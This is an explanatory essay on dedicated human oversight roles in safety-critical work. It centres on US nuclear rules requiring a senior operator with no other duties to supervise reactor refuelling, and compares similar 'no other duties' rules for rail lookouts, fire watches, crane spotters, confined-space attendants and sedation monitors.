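# Dedicated human oversight of high-risk steps in safety-critical industries

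## What a dedicated oversight role is

In a dedicated oversight role, one named, qualified person watches a defined step of a dangerous operation, has the authority to stop it, and has no other duties during that step. Safety rules in several industries create such roles. The clearest example is in nuclear power, where US law requires one whenever a plant loads fuel into a reactor.

Every eighteen months or two years, the staff of a typical US plant shut the reactor down, lift the head off its steel vessel and flood the space above with water, which cools the fuel and shields the people. A crew on a bridge over the water then uses a long mast to move the fuel assemblies, which are bundles of thin metal tubes about four metres long, filled with uranium pellets. The crew grips one assembly at a time and lifts it out of the core or lowers it into its assigned place. If the crew puts fresh fuel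 in the wrong position, the core, with its vessel open, may come closer to a chain reaction than its designers allowed for. If the crew drops an assembly, some of the tubes may break and release radioactive gas.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, set out the roles for refuelling a reactor in *IE Circular No. 80-21, Regulation of Refueling Crews* (1980). A senior operator, who is licensed both to operate a reactor's controls and to direct other licensed operators, supervises from the refuelling deck. The senior operator does not move anything and has "no other concurrent responsibilities" during the work. Another licensed person stays in the control room, watches the instruments that track reactivity (roughly, how close the core is to sustaining a chain reaction) and keeps in direct contact with the crew. The crew members may be unlicensed if the plant has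 trained and certified them.

So the supervisor on the deck is one of several protections. The two licensed people also see different things. Control room instruments can show a neutron count starting to climb, but not that the crew has picked up the wrong assembly.

### Five features

Five features together define the role. Regulations state some of them explicitly and only imply others, so the list is a basis for comparing regulations and does not paraphrase any one of them.

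1. The step has bounds. It starts and ends at points that everyone involved can recognise, and an error inside it can do serious harm that is hard to undo.
2. One named person holds the post. Anybody present could say who it is.
3. That person has proven competence in the step, usually through an examination and a licence.
4. The person is present, close enough to see the work and intervene in it, and has stop authority: the power to halt the step at once without asking anyone's permission.
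5. The person has no other duties until the step is over. This binds the employer as well as the overseer, since the employer may not hand over extra tasks, however small.

The steps that require a dedicated supervisor have to be defined carefully. US nuclear practice uses the term core alteration, which means the movement of fuel or other components that affect reactivity inside the reactor vessel. An unofficial study page for operators, *Q94 — Defueling Core Alteration SRO Supervision*, works through a case from a plant procedure that defines a core alteration as any movement of fuel, neutron sources or reactivity control components while the vessel head is off and fuel is inside. Unlatching the control rods from their drive shafts counts, even though no fuel has been moved yet, and the supervisor has to be present because it could affect reactivity. Lifting out the upper internals, a steel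 structure weighing many tonnes, does not count.

A dedicated oversight role works poorly for a step with no clear end. Some reactor designs can take on fuel while they run. The NRC's newer licensing framework, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, still requires a dedicated supervisor for core alterations in general, but not for refuelling while such a reactor operates at power. One plausible reason is that this kind of refuelling is part of everyday running, so a supervisor with no other duties would be needed permanently. Whatever the reason, the exception shows a limit of the role that will matter for machines that run all day.

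In the nuclear case, the overseer must be competent at this particular step. Nobody may act as an operator or senior operator without an NRC licence, according to the licensing rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The senior operator examination includes initial core loading, changes to the core's arrangement, and fuel-handling facilities and procedures, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, which reprints federal rules. A narrower senior licence covers only fuel handling, and the NRC described it as a classification for specialised refuelling crews. Its holder cannot run a control room, but overseeing this step does not require that ability.

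FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.55.13 General exemptions* allows people without a licence to load, unload or shift fuel in the vessel only "under the direction and in the presence of" a licensed senior operator. If the senior operator leaves the deck, an unlicensed crane operator may not continue. Being on call or reading the log the next morning is not direct supervision in this sense. Under the NRC circular, the refuelling foreman directly supervises only the movement of fuel in and out of the reactor, and indirectly supervises the handling of fuel elsewhere.

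Stop authority is the part of the role with the least support in the written rule. The regulation on fuel loading, as it stands in the eCFR, requires a licensed person "to directly supervise the activity" and forbids the plant to assign that person other duties. It doesn't mention a power to stop the work. That power is easy to infer, because a senior operator directs other people's work and anyone who directs a crew can tell it to halt. But an inferred power is weaker than a written one when the outage is running late and a manager wants to know why the crane isn't moving.

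Stopping work sometimes means first moving a component to a safe place. An assembly hanging from a mast over an open core, for example, is in a poor place to stay. Under the procedure on the *Q94 — Defueling Core Alteration SRO Supervision* page, the crew can still finish moving a component to a safe location after an order to suspend core alterations. Whoever has stop authority therefore needs to know, or have worked out beforehand, what a safe stopping place is. On a refuelling deck it is usually a slot in a rack, but it is much harder to specify for a car on a motorway or a rocket in flight.

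The role is *dedicated* because the person doing it is barred from other duties. This ban is probably the feature employers would most like to bargain over, because it requires a scarce, well-paid specialist to spend hours on what may look like doing nothing if all goes well.

### Four arrangements that resemble it

High-hazard industries involve a second person in a task in many ways, and people who write about "human oversight" tend not to distinguish between these arrangements. Four of them are similar to the dedicated role but distinct from it.

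In an independent check, one person verifies work that another has done. For spent-fuel storage, the NRC requires that inspectors be people other than those who performed the activity being inspected. Ameren, which runs the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri, lists peer-checking, concurrent verification and independent verification as separate tools. In common industry usage, a peer-checker watches a colleague act in order to catch a slip before it happens. In concurrent verification, two people confirm an action together, at the same time and place. In independent verification, the checker confirms the result afterwards without relying on the first person's account. Each of these checks covers a particular action or its result, such as whether a valve is shut, and the checker can then return to other work. A dedicated overseer watches the whole sequence, including the parts that no written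 check covers.

Ameren's list also includes "Stop When Unsure" among the common tools for preventing errors, so the overseer isn't the only person with the power to stop work. At a well-run plant, the crane operator should stop when unsure too. But the overseer has more time and attention to notice a reason to stop, because he or she isn't aligning a mast or reading out serial numbers.

A two-person rule forbids anyone to act alone. Either two authorised people must be present, or each must perform part of the act, such as turning a key. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, chiefly so that no single person can misuse one. Both people may be busy with the task, neither has to be senior to the other, and neither has to be there only to watch. Two crane operators with no supervisor would therefore satisfy a two-person rule but not the rule for loading fuel.

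A hold point is a stage that work may not pass without sign-off. The NRC rule on spent-fuel storage provides for inspection hold points, beyond which work should not continue until the company's designated representative consents, and requires the company to mark them in its documents. Sign-off can also come from a regulator. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can specify that a company may not begin a safety-related change to a plant under construction, or move from one stage of the change to the next, without ONR's consent.

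If the person who should sign at a hold point falls asleep, the work waits, but if the person overseeing a fuel move falls asleep, the work continues and nobody may notice that the protection is gone. This is a good reason to use hold points wherever an operation has enough natural pauses for inspection. Moving a fuel assembly doesn't. Any trouble is likely to come between pauses, while the load is moving, and an inspection beforehand won't detect it. A plant can use both arrangements, with a sign-off before fuel loading begins and an overseer while it is under way.

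The general shift supervisor is the easiest of the four to mistake for a dedicated overseer, because much the same kind of person does both jobs. The eCFR text requires every US nuclear plant to have a senior operator responsible for overall plant operation on site whenever any unit contains fuel. That person deals with alarms, maintenance, staffing and anything else that comes up during the shift, so they have to be interruptible, which would be a defect in someone overseeing work on a refuelling deck. The shift supervisor also cannot fill the fuel-loading post, because responsibility for overall plant operation counts as another duty. The regulation's minimum staffing table requires only one senior operator on shift at a single-unit plant that is shut down for refuelling, so that plant needs a second senior licence-holder on site when fuel moves in the core, though the narrower fuel-handling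 licence is enough.

### Watching people and watching machines

The no-other-duties rule addresses one threat to attention, competing work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform in working systems and with equipment, have named two others that directly affect a watcher's job. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a watcher's detection of rare signals as the watch goes on. Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of a machine because it has usually worked.

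Neither of these comes from having too much to do. A person whose only task is to watch an uneventful operation may even be more prone to the vigilance decrement than someone with a little other work to help them stay alert. This is the obvious concern about a dedicated oversight role, and reading the regulations can't settle it, because keeping other tasks away from a person doesn't ensure that the person notices problems.

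The next questions are whether the design works when people watch other people, and whether it still works when they watch a machine that acts by itself.

They are separate questions because work on the refuelling deck is in many ways easy to supervise. The crew moves one assembly at a time, slowly and in plain view. The people at the controls are trained, can hear a shout, and have their own reasons to be careful, and the job ends. If a machine that decides its own next action replaces the crew, several of the five features become harder to maintain at once. The machine may run around the clock, which removes the bounds. It may act faster than anyone can react, in which case the supervisor has the authority to stop it but not the time. The watcher may be a remote supervisor, a person who oversees one or more machines from another place, whose "presence" is limited to what the video link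 and sensors deliver. And if the machine rarely errs, conditions are close to ideal for automation complacency.

Nuclear regulators have begun to face this question too. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), a slide presentation from February, lists remote and autonomous operations and alternatives to the current minimum staffing rules among the new issues that NRC staff expect from advanced reactors. In May the agency published a proposed framework for microreactors, very small reactors that a company might license as a fleet. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support for autonomous operations among the framework's departures from traditional licensing. Existing plants may see changes as well. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC wanted a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules, including those for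 existing plants, to remove outdated requirements and make the rest more flexible.

AI companies, rocket launch ranges and developers of driverless vehicles must each decide whether to keep a person watching and, if so, where that person sits and how many machines one person can watch at once.

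## The rule for loading nuclear fuel

A refuelling crew assembles, piece by piece, a reactor core that will later sustain a chain reaction, and must not start one during loading. The US rule on supervising this work is short, and its wording is easier to understand with some knowledge of how a core approaches a chain reaction and what the instruments show as it does.

### Reactivity and the margin below criticality

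When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Physicists describe a core by its multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is exactly 1, the chain reaction just sustains itself and the core is critical. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away unless something supplies more neutrons. Reactivity expresses the distance from criticality as (k − 1)/k. It is zero for a critical core and about −0.053 for a core with a k of 0.95.

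During refuelling, materials that absorb neutrons keep k down. These include control rods and, in pressurised-water reactors (the most common type), boric acid dissolved in the water. A common refuelling limit for these reactors is a k of 0.95, which leaves a margin of 0.05 for mistakes. Putting fresh fuel in a slot meant for used fuel takes up some of that margin. So does fresh water that leaks in and dilutes the boric acid, and nobody on the deck can see that dilution.

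Human supervision of fuel loading is useful only while the core is still subcritical, because people react too slowly to control what can happen after that. A core slightly above critical gains power gradually at first, because about 0.65% of the neutrons from splitting uranium-235 arrive late, up to a minute or so after the split. Once the multiplication factor k exceeds 1 by more than that share, growth no longer depends on the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times over within a second, before anyone could act on a supervisor's order to stop.

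### An inverse-count example

A subcritical core still contains neutrons if it has a source, such as a small capsule that emits them steadily. Each source neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total, 1 + k + k² + …, equals 1/(1 − k), which is 10 neutrons per source neutron when k is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99.

The count from a neutron counter therefore climbs ever more steeply as the core nears criticality, which makes the curve hard to extend by eye. Crews instead plot the inverse count, which is the first count divided by the current count. This number falls towards zero as k approaches 1, and crews can extend the line to zero with a ruler.

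Suppose a crew loading a brand-new core first reads the counter with 20 assemblies in place, then again at 45 and 60.

| Assemblies in the core | Neutron count | Inverse count | k, if it was 0.80 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100/100 = 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 200 | 100/200 = 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 500 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 70 (extrapolated) | – | 0 | 1.00 |

The crew can make the prediction from the inverse count alone, without the last column. The inverse count fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as the crew loaded 25 assemblies between the first two readings, so it would reach zero after another 25, at 70 assemblies. The third reading falls on the same line.

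If the plan was to load 150 assemblies with the core subcritical throughout, the crew should have stopped at 45. The count has doubled by then, which means that half the original distance to criticality is gone, and adding another 25 assemblies would use up the other half. A doubled count doesn't look alarming, but a crew that waits for a dramatic number will see one very late, because on this line the count is 1,000 at 65 assemblies and 5,000 at 69.

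Real plots are messier, partly because neutrons arrive at random. A total count of 100 has a typical error of about 10, and a total of 200 has an error of about 14. With totals that small, the first two readings would put the critical loading anywhere from about 65 to 77 assemblies, so crews count for longer to narrow the range. The counter's position also matters. An assembly placed right beside it can raise the count while bringing the core only slightly closer to critical. An assembly on the far side may bring the core much closer while barely raising the count, and then the line stays flat for a while before it plunges. Because this second case is dangerous, crews should use several counters and act on the most pessimistic prediction.

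An odd point on the plot may come from noise, geometry or a real approach to criticality, and somebody has to judge which. At a routine refuelling, the fuel is better known and the neutron count usually changes less, but somebody still has to make the same judgement.

### From plant licences to a federal rule

The present rule requires a senior operator, or one whose license is limited to fuel handling, to be present to directly supervise any core alteration and to have no other duties during that time. The rule appears in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.54(m)(2)(iv). The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of answers to questions from plants, restates it.

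Before the rule existed, the duty applied through technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to each reactor's licence. The NRC's *Regulation of Refueling Crews* (Circular 80-21, 1980) took its ban on concurrent responsibilities from the standard version of these specifications.

The general regulation of the time was much looser. It required a senior operator to be present "at the facility" during refuelling, so one sitting in an office on the far side of the site would have met the requirement. *Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants* (Dircks, 1982) reproduces the regulation. William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote the paper to ask the agency's commissioners to approve a new one.

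The change came with the staffing reforms that followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. On 31 July 1980 the NRC sent a letter, now known as Generic Letter 80-72, to every operating plant and every company building or licensing one. The letter, *Interim Criteria for Shift Staffing* (1980), deals mostly with the control room, but item g covers fuel. It requires a licensed senior operator, in addition to the ordinary crew, to supervise core alterations directly. This person "may have fuel handling duties but shall not have other concurrent operational duties". Plants about to receive a licence, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, had to comply at once. Plants already running had until July 1982.

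The NRC issued Circular 80-21 six weeks later, after inspectors found that some plants were misreading the requirements for handling fuel. In it, the NRC interpreted "directly supervised" to mean supervision from the refuelling deck. The circular did not order plants to do anything, or even to reply.

By July 1982, according to Dircks, the NRC had applied the interim criteria to every reactor licensed since the accident, and most older plants had adopted them through their technical specifications. He proposed writing them into the regulations for all plants. NRC staff had also considered individual orders, which would have been quicker but might have led to uneven results from plant to plant, and a policy statement, which would have been unenforceable. According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, a page from its record of how it settled post-accident safety issues, the agency published the proposal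 on 30 August 1982 and the commissioners approved the final rule in April 1983. The NRC expected the rule to codify what plants were already doing and to have minimal impact on them.

The wording shifted along the way.

| Text | Who supervises a core alteration | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation before 1983, in Dircks | A senior operator, present somewhere at the plant | No restriction |
| Standard technical specifications, in the NRC circular | A senior operator, or one limited to fuel handling | No other concurrent responsibilities |
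| NRC letter, July 1980 | A senior operator | Fuel-handling duties allowed, other concurrent operational duties forbidden |
| Draft rule, July 1982, in Dircks | A senior operator | The plant may not assign other duties |
| Present rule, in the NRC feedback | A senior operator, or one limited to fuel handling | No other duties |

Two of these changes matter in practice. First, the 1982 draft called for someone "to supervise the activity", without the word "directly", and did not mention the limited licence. The present rule has both, so it is closer to the old technical specifications than the draft was. Second, the draft put the duty on the plant. The technical specifications describe a supervisor who has no other responsibilities, whereas the draft forbids the plant to assign any. The present rule keeps this prohibition, and the 2026 framework for advanced reactors, as the eCFR gives it,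 applies it in almost the same words to one class of reactor. The older paragraph is in Part 50, one of the parts that the NRC proposed to amend on 1 July 2026 in a 553-page overhaul reported in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### The reasons given, and the missing one

These documents explain the control-room rules fairly well. Dircks wrote that a senior operator had to be in the control room of a running reactor at all times so that supervision and technical expertise would be on hand in an accident. A second senior operator was necessary because the shift supervisor had to be free to walk around the plant. Both reasons come directly from the accident at Three Mile Island, which began while the reactor was running and which the operators misunderstood as it happened.

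None of this concerns fuel loading. The draft notice explains the control-room paragraph, the requirement for a senior operator on site and the staffing table, but not the core-alteration paragraph. The 1980 letter gives no reason for item g either. *ACRS Comments on Rulemaking Concerning Staffing at Nuclear Power Plants* (1982), from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who advise the NRC, covers only the control room and the qualifications of the shift crew.

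The reason for the rule is unstated and has to be inferred. The best clue is in Circular 80-21. NRC regulations define a reactor's "controls" as any apparatus whose operation directly affects reactivity or power, and a machine that lowers fuel into a core fits that definition. The NRC therefore says that whoever runs the machine over the reactor must be a licensed operator, unless the plant's technical specifications provide for a senior operator to supervise the work.

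The supervisor's licence substitutes for the licences that the crew doesn't have. That would explain the ban on other duties, because a supervisor whose judgement replaces several people's qualifications needs to be paying attention. This is only an inference, though, and the ban also applies when the machine operator does hold a licence.

There is some evidence that NRC staff were worried about distraction at the time. Larry Crocker of the NRC told a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Subcommittee on Human Factors* (1982) that since the accident, plants had relieved shift supervisors of unnecessary administrative duties and limited control room access to essential people. He did not mention fuel loading in his opening account of the reforms, but the concern is much the same.

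In 1982, the committee thought that requiring a senior operator in the control room 100 percent of the time was too restrictive. Harold Lewis, a member, went further and argued that short absences add correspondingly little risk. This is a reasonable point for a reactor at power. Nobody can pause the reactor while a senior operator goes to the toilet, so a rule that allows no absences requires a spare senior operator for every short break.

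The argument is weaker on a refuelling deck, where the crew can set the assembly down in a safe place and wait ten minutes. Continuous supervision then adds some time to the outage schedule but doesn't require a spare specialist. The risk is also concentrated in the minutes when fuel is moving, so a short absence during those minutes accounts for a much larger share of it. Lewis's complaint that the proposed rule called for "more SROs, not better SROs" (senior reactor operators) is harder to answer, because a ban on other duties guarantees the supervisor's time but doesn't improve their skill.

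### One fuel move

The circular fixes the main posts, as described earlier, and the rest of this sequence follows common practice, which varies from plant to plant.

The supervisor on the deck has the move sheet, which lists each assembly's serial number, present position and destination. Another crew member drives the machine. The licensed person in the control room usually talks to them by headset.

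1. The crew and the control room check that they can hear each other. The control room reports the neutron count, and the supervisor reads out the next line of the move sheet.
2. The machine operator steers the bridge to the assembly and reads back its coordinates. Somebody checks the serial number, often through an underwater camera.
3. The operator lowers the mast and closes the gripper. Before anyone lifts, the crew confirms that the gripper has latched, from an indicator light and from the weight on the load gauge.
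4. The assembly comes up and crosses to its slot. The supervisor watches for snags, a swinging load or a bridge heading the wrong way.
5. The operator lowers the assembly. Reactivity changes in these seconds, and the control room watches the count as the fuel goes in.
6. When the assembly is fully down and the count has steadied, the operator opens the gripper, and the crew marks the line as complete.

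Either licensed person may have a reason to stop. The supervisor might see a load gauge reading too low for a full assembly, which suggests a poor grip. The one in the control room might see the neutron count double when it should barely have changed, and must then use the headset to warn someone who can halt the machine. If the headset line goes dead, one of the conditions for moving fuel is no longer met, and the crew should stop even though nothing is wrong with the fuel.

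Some plants add another observer alongside the supervising senior operator. One plant's technical specifications, in an amendment held by the NRC, require a member of its reactor analyst group to directly monitor every fuel move within the core. The analyst presumably follows the physics, such as the plot of inverse counts, so that the supervisor can keep watching the deck.

### The licence limited to fuel handling

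People who hold the full senior licence are in demand during an outage, so a plant may prefer to give the post on the deck to a refuelling foreman, who holds the narrower licence.

The licence carries most of the usual conditions for operators' licences. According to the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, it is valid only at the plant for which the NRC issued it, so a foreman who travels from plant to plant with a refuelling contractor can't use the same licence at each one. It expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the company. Holders need a medical examination every two years, and they must complete a requalification programme with a written examination and an annual operating test. The written examination takes account of any limit on the licence, so it can leave out tasks a fuel handler will never do.

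To keep the licence active, its holder must generally work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. Under the eCFR definition, a shift counts only if the plant's technical specifications require a licence for the post and the holder is responsible for its duties. Time spent as an extra helper doesn't count, according to the NRC feedback, and neither does a shift that starts in one quarter and ends in the next.

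A fuel-handling supervisor can hardly meet that standard at a plant with one reactor. An eighteen-month cycle spans six quarters, and the refuelling outage lasts about a month, so it falls in only one or two of them. In the other quarters there is no core alteration to supervise, so the licence goes inactive.

Under the regulations in the eCFR, a senior operator with a full licence whose active status has lapsed must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of an active senior operator, including a complete tour of the plant. A senior operator licensed only for fuel handling needs just one supervised shift. In both cases, the plant must also certify that the person's qualifications are current.

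One shift is little practice for a job that a person last did a year and a half ago, but the job is narrow and the requalification programme continues between outages. Plants asked when and where a fuel handler should stand the one shift, how closely somebody had to direct it, and whether a licence holder could stay active between outages. The NRC moved its answers into its examination standards. The timing is difficult because the work that would refresh the supervisor's skill itself requires an active supervisor. The natural solution is for a returning foreman to spend the first shift of the outage beside someone whose licence is already active.

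### Hard cases

The July 1980 letter seems to allow the supervisor to run the machine, because it permits fuel-handling duties. One could read the present rule the same way, since moving fuel arguably isn't an "other" duty when fuel movement is the activity being supervised.

The stricter reading is better. A person can directly supervise an activity only if someone else is carrying it out, and Circular 80-21 describes the equipment operator and the supervisor as two people. The NRC's answer on medically restricted supervisors, discussed next, also depends on other people being at the machine. And a supervisor who is lining up a mast can't give full attention to supervising, which is what the ban on other duties protects.

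The 1980 definitions quoted in the NRC circular complicate the distinction between supervising and operating, because a person who directs someone else to operate a control legally counts as operating it. But this definition determines who needs a licence, not who should physically operate the controls.

The allowance in the letter can make sense even if the supervisor does not operate the controls. Reading out the move sheet, checking serial numbers and keeping the log are fuel-handling duties in some sense, and they keep the supervisor's attention on the fuel being moved. A plant that had its supervisor operate the machine would have a weak case under the present wording, though none of these texts explicitly forbids it.

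**May someone with a "no solo" licence fill the post?** The NRC puts a "no solo" restriction on the licences of operators with certain medical conditions, so that someone who could help or take over is always on duty with them. In the control room, a restricted senior operator who manipulates the controls must have another licensed operator in view. It was unclear whether the same applied on the refuelling deck until June 2011, when the NRC added question 605.13 to its feedback document.

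Such a person may supervise fuel loading if someone who can summon help is in view. This condition is less strict than the one in the control room, and the second person needs no licence. The NRC reasoned that if the supervisor collapsed, the people moving the fuel could stop safely and call for assistance. It said that requiring another licensed operator in view would "likely negate the reason to have the restricted SRO present in the first place".

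This makes sense if the supervisor collapses, because everyone on the deck would notice. It works less well if the supervisor is present but distracted, because the crew then has no cue to stop.

Reactor sites also store fuel in a pool, often in a separate building, where assemblies may be moving while others go into the core. Circular 80-21 is somewhat inconsistent about whether the supervisor may oversee both. It rules out other concurrent responsibilities but also has the refuelling foreman indirectly supervise fuel handling elsewhere. There is a similar tension in the specifications of the plant with the reactor analysts, which make a senior operator or fuel-handling senior operator responsible for all fuel movement on the site.

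Perhaps the NRC regarded fuel handling as a single duty, with some of the work nearby and some farther away. That would also fit the July 1980 letter. But a phone call about a stuck fuel assembly in the pool building takes as much of the supervisor's attention as one about a stuck valve. A cautious plant would pause one of the two operations or name a second supervisor.

Under the NRC's 1980 circular, the supervisor may not watch remotely by camera, because direct supervision means supervision from the deck. A camera might well give a better view of a gripper ten metres under water than leaning over a rail does, and crews use cameras for that reason. A supervisor on the deck can look at the screen and still see the bridge, the cables and the crew's faces. The circular didn't explain why the supervisor must be on the deck, so it offers no test for deciding when a remote view would be good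 enough.

### What can go wrong with a supervisor in place

Some mistakes are hard to see from the deck, even for an attentive supervisor. If the crew skips one line of the move sheet without noticing, each assembly that then arrives from the pool goes into the slot meant for the one before it. Each move looks normal because the gripper latches, the load is right, the assembly settles into an empty slot and the crew ticks a line. Only someone who compares the serial number with the slot would notice the error, and a supervisor who has checked thirty correct pairs may not read the thirty-first carefully.

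The neutron monitors may not reveal this slip either. If neighbouring assemblies are similar, swapping them barely changes the count. The count rises noticeably only if the shift brings several fresh assemblies together, which could happen many moves after the original mistake. A better defence is the check that plants commonly make after loading, when they run a camera over the whole core and compare every serial number with the plan, preferably using people who did not load it. This check finds a wrong core before startup, but it can't protect the crew during loading, when the margin below criticality has to absorb the error.

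Fuel drops or snags in plain view, so the supervisor has a good chance of seeing it begin, but perhaps only a second or two to react. Preparation therefore matters more than reaction, such as refusing to lift until the latch indicator and the load gauge agree, or slowing the bridge before it reaches an obstruction.

The ban on other duties does not address tiredness. The July 1980 letter limited overtime for licensed operators to 12 hours at a stretch and 72 hours in a week. The NRC revised the guidance that November, and the version attached to the paper by Dircks kept both limits but excluded extended shutdowns for refuelling. The limits therefore did not apply in the weeks when a fuel-handling supervisor works. The revision required an operator who had worked more than 12 hours during such a shutdown to take a 12-hour break before going on shift in the control room, but it had no matching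 requirement for the deck.

Practice varied. The plant with the reactor analysts wrote into its technical specifications that its overtime guidelines would also apply during refuelling shutdowns. But for some years a plant could follow the guidance fully and still have a supervisor on the deck who had no other duties but had been awake for far too long. The NRC has since put binding rules on fatigue into a separate part of its regulations.

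## What "no other duties" forbids

It is unclear whether the ban on other duties during fuel loading covers logs, phone calls and fuel moving in the next building. Regulators in other industries have also tried to protect a watcher's attention. Some prohibit giving the watcher other work, such as sweeping, while others allow it if it doesn't interfere with the watch.

The rules fall into four kinds. A total ban excludes every other duty. An interference ban excludes only duties that might interfere with the watching. A graded ban becomes stricter as the danger grows. A phase ban forbids non-essential work during a fixed part of an operation, usually for everyone at the controls.

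In practice, the kinds of ban differ mainly in whether the inspector has to make a judgement. An inspector who sees the watcher sweeping has seen a violation of a total ban, but under an interference ban the inspector also has to argue that the sweeping might have interfered with the watch, and the foreman who assigned the sweeping will disagree.

### Total bans

When track workers are on a line still open to trains, US rules require a watchman/lookout to spot approaching trains and warn the crew. Under the regulation in the eCFR, lookouts "shall devote full attention to detecting the approach of trains" and "shall not be assigned any other duties" while serving in that role.

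The rule is strict because even a short distraction cuts into the safety margin. Everyone must be in a safe place at least 15 seconds before a train at the line's maximum speed could arrive. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026) gives the example of a worker who needs 10 seconds to get clear, so the warning has to come at least 25 seconds ahead. A train at 80 miles an hour covers almost 900 metres in that time. If the train comes into view at that distance and the lookout spends the next five seconds handing someone a spanner, the train is about 180 metres closer when the warning comes, and the 15-second margin falls to 10.

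The Federal Railroad Administration reads the ban literally. After giving the warning, a lookout may not help a welder remove tools, and remains a lookout until told that everyone is clear of the track. The person in charge of the gang may serve as lookout only while doing nothing else, not even directing the gang. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, has repeated a rail-safety committee's advice that lookouts give approaching trains their "sole attention".

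Barring the lookout from other work takes a larger share of labour from small crews. If one of two signal maintainers keeps lookout, the pair loses half its labour, while a gang of ten loses only a tenth. Small crews are therefore the most tempted to let the lookout help, and they have nobody else to notice a train.

Hot work in a shipyard, such as welding or torch cutting, can ignite insulation or paint on the far side of a steel wall. While hot work is in progress, an employer "must not assign other duties to a fire watch", according to the regulation in the eCFR's *Fire Protection in Shipyard Employment* (2004, text current on 7 August 2026). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, developed the rule through negotiated rulemaking, according to OSHA's *Fire Protection in Shipyard Employment* (2004). In that process, an agency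 drafts a rule with the people it will affect, so shipyard employers presumably had a say in a total ban that restricts their own staffing.

The shipyard ban on other duties applies only while hot work is in progress, but the fire watch must normally stay for at least 30 minutes after the work is complete. Read literally, the rule would let an employer ask the fire watch to coil hoses during that half-hour, when a smouldering fire may first become noticeable. The fire watch would still need a clear view of the area, but that is a weaker protection than having no other duties.

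An employer can also avoid needing a fire watch, which is required only under listed conditions, such as when combustible material within 35 feet can't be removed or shielded. An employer short of workers therefore has a reason to clear the material away, which is probably safer than having someone watch it.

US crane rules have a similar effect. A crane that gets too close to a power line can electrocute its crew, so the rules set minimum distances, such as 10 feet for lines of up to 50 kilovolts. One way to maintain the distance is to use a dedicated spotter. Under the definition on FindLaw, current in January 2025, the spotter's "sole responsibility" is to watch the gap between the power line and the crane and its load, and to make sure the operator keeps the minimum distance.

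For ordinary work near a line, the employer may choose another measure instead of a spotter, such as a proximity alarm. A spotter is required if the operator can't see the warning line that marks the limit, according to the text at FindLaw. OSHA's *Power line safety (all voltages)* also requires one for the rare jobs that must go closer than the usual minimum distance. On those jobs, the spotter stays in continuous contact with the operator and has a visual aid for judging the distance, such as a line painted on the ground. The person who directs the safety procedures, who may not be the spotter, has the explicit authority to stop work.

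The wording of a total ban matters when watchers distract themselves. A fire watch who scrolls through a phone is doing the job badly, but the employer hasn't broken a ban on assigning other duties, because nobody assigned one. A railway lookout who does the same has clearly failed to give the required full attention.

### Interference bans

Workers enter tanks, sewers and silos that they can't easily leave. If such a space may contain bad air or another serious hazard, US rules require an attendant outside to keep track of the people inside and order them out if conditions change. The construction rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), forbids only "duties that might interfere with the attendant's primary duty" to assess and protect those people.

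An attendant may therefore pass a spanner through the hatch if it takes only a moment and nothing is going wrong. The word "might" makes the rule fairly demanding, because an employer can't defend an errand by showing that it caused no harm. But someone on site still has to decide beforehand whether the errand is harmless, and the person deciding is often the one who wants it done.

On some roofs, a safety monitor warns workers who stray too near the edge. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires the monitor to be on the same surface, within sight and close enough to talk. The monitor may not have other responsibilities "which could take the monitor's attention from the monitoring function".

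OSHA's training material is inconsistent about whether a safety monitor may do any other work. The speaker notes for OSHA's *Fall Protection Plan Safety Monitor Duties* describe watching exposed workers as the monitor's "sole purpose", which sounds like a total ban. But they then exclude any other job that "would distract" the monitor, which is a narrower ban than the "could" in the FAQ. The notes could therefore support either a foreman who wants the monitor to sort shingles or an inspector who objects.

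A worker can step off a roof in a second or two, so a roofing monitor usually has less time to react than a railway lookout. If regulators had based the strictness of each ban on how quickly the danger develops, they would have banned roofing monitors from all other duties, as they did railway lookouts.

The international rules for watchkeeping at sea are in the code attached to the seafarers' training convention. A lookout must be able to give full attention to looking out and may not take on duties that could interfere. The code adds a fixed rule to this interference ban, which is that the helmsman doesn't count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel and nothing to impair night vision. Naming the most common conflict in advance is a simple way to improve an interference ban, because it removes the argument crews would otherwise have most often.

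A daylight exception also allows the officer in charge of the watch to be the only lookout, after considering the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and only if help can come to the bridge at once. This frees a seafarer for other work, typically maintenance on deck, but the officer making the decision knows that this work needs doing.

### Graded bans

Doctors often sedate patients for procedures that don't need full anaesthesia, such as looking into the bowel with a camera. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2002 guidance on sedation calls for someone other than the person performing the procedure to monitor the patient. How much else the monitor may do depends on the depth of sedation.

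Under moderate sedation, the patient responds to speech or a light touch and breathes without help. Once the patient is stable, the person monitoring may help with minor, interruptible tasks as long as monitoring continues. Under deep sedation, the patient is hard to rouse and may need help to keep breathing. The person monitoring should then have no other responsibilities.

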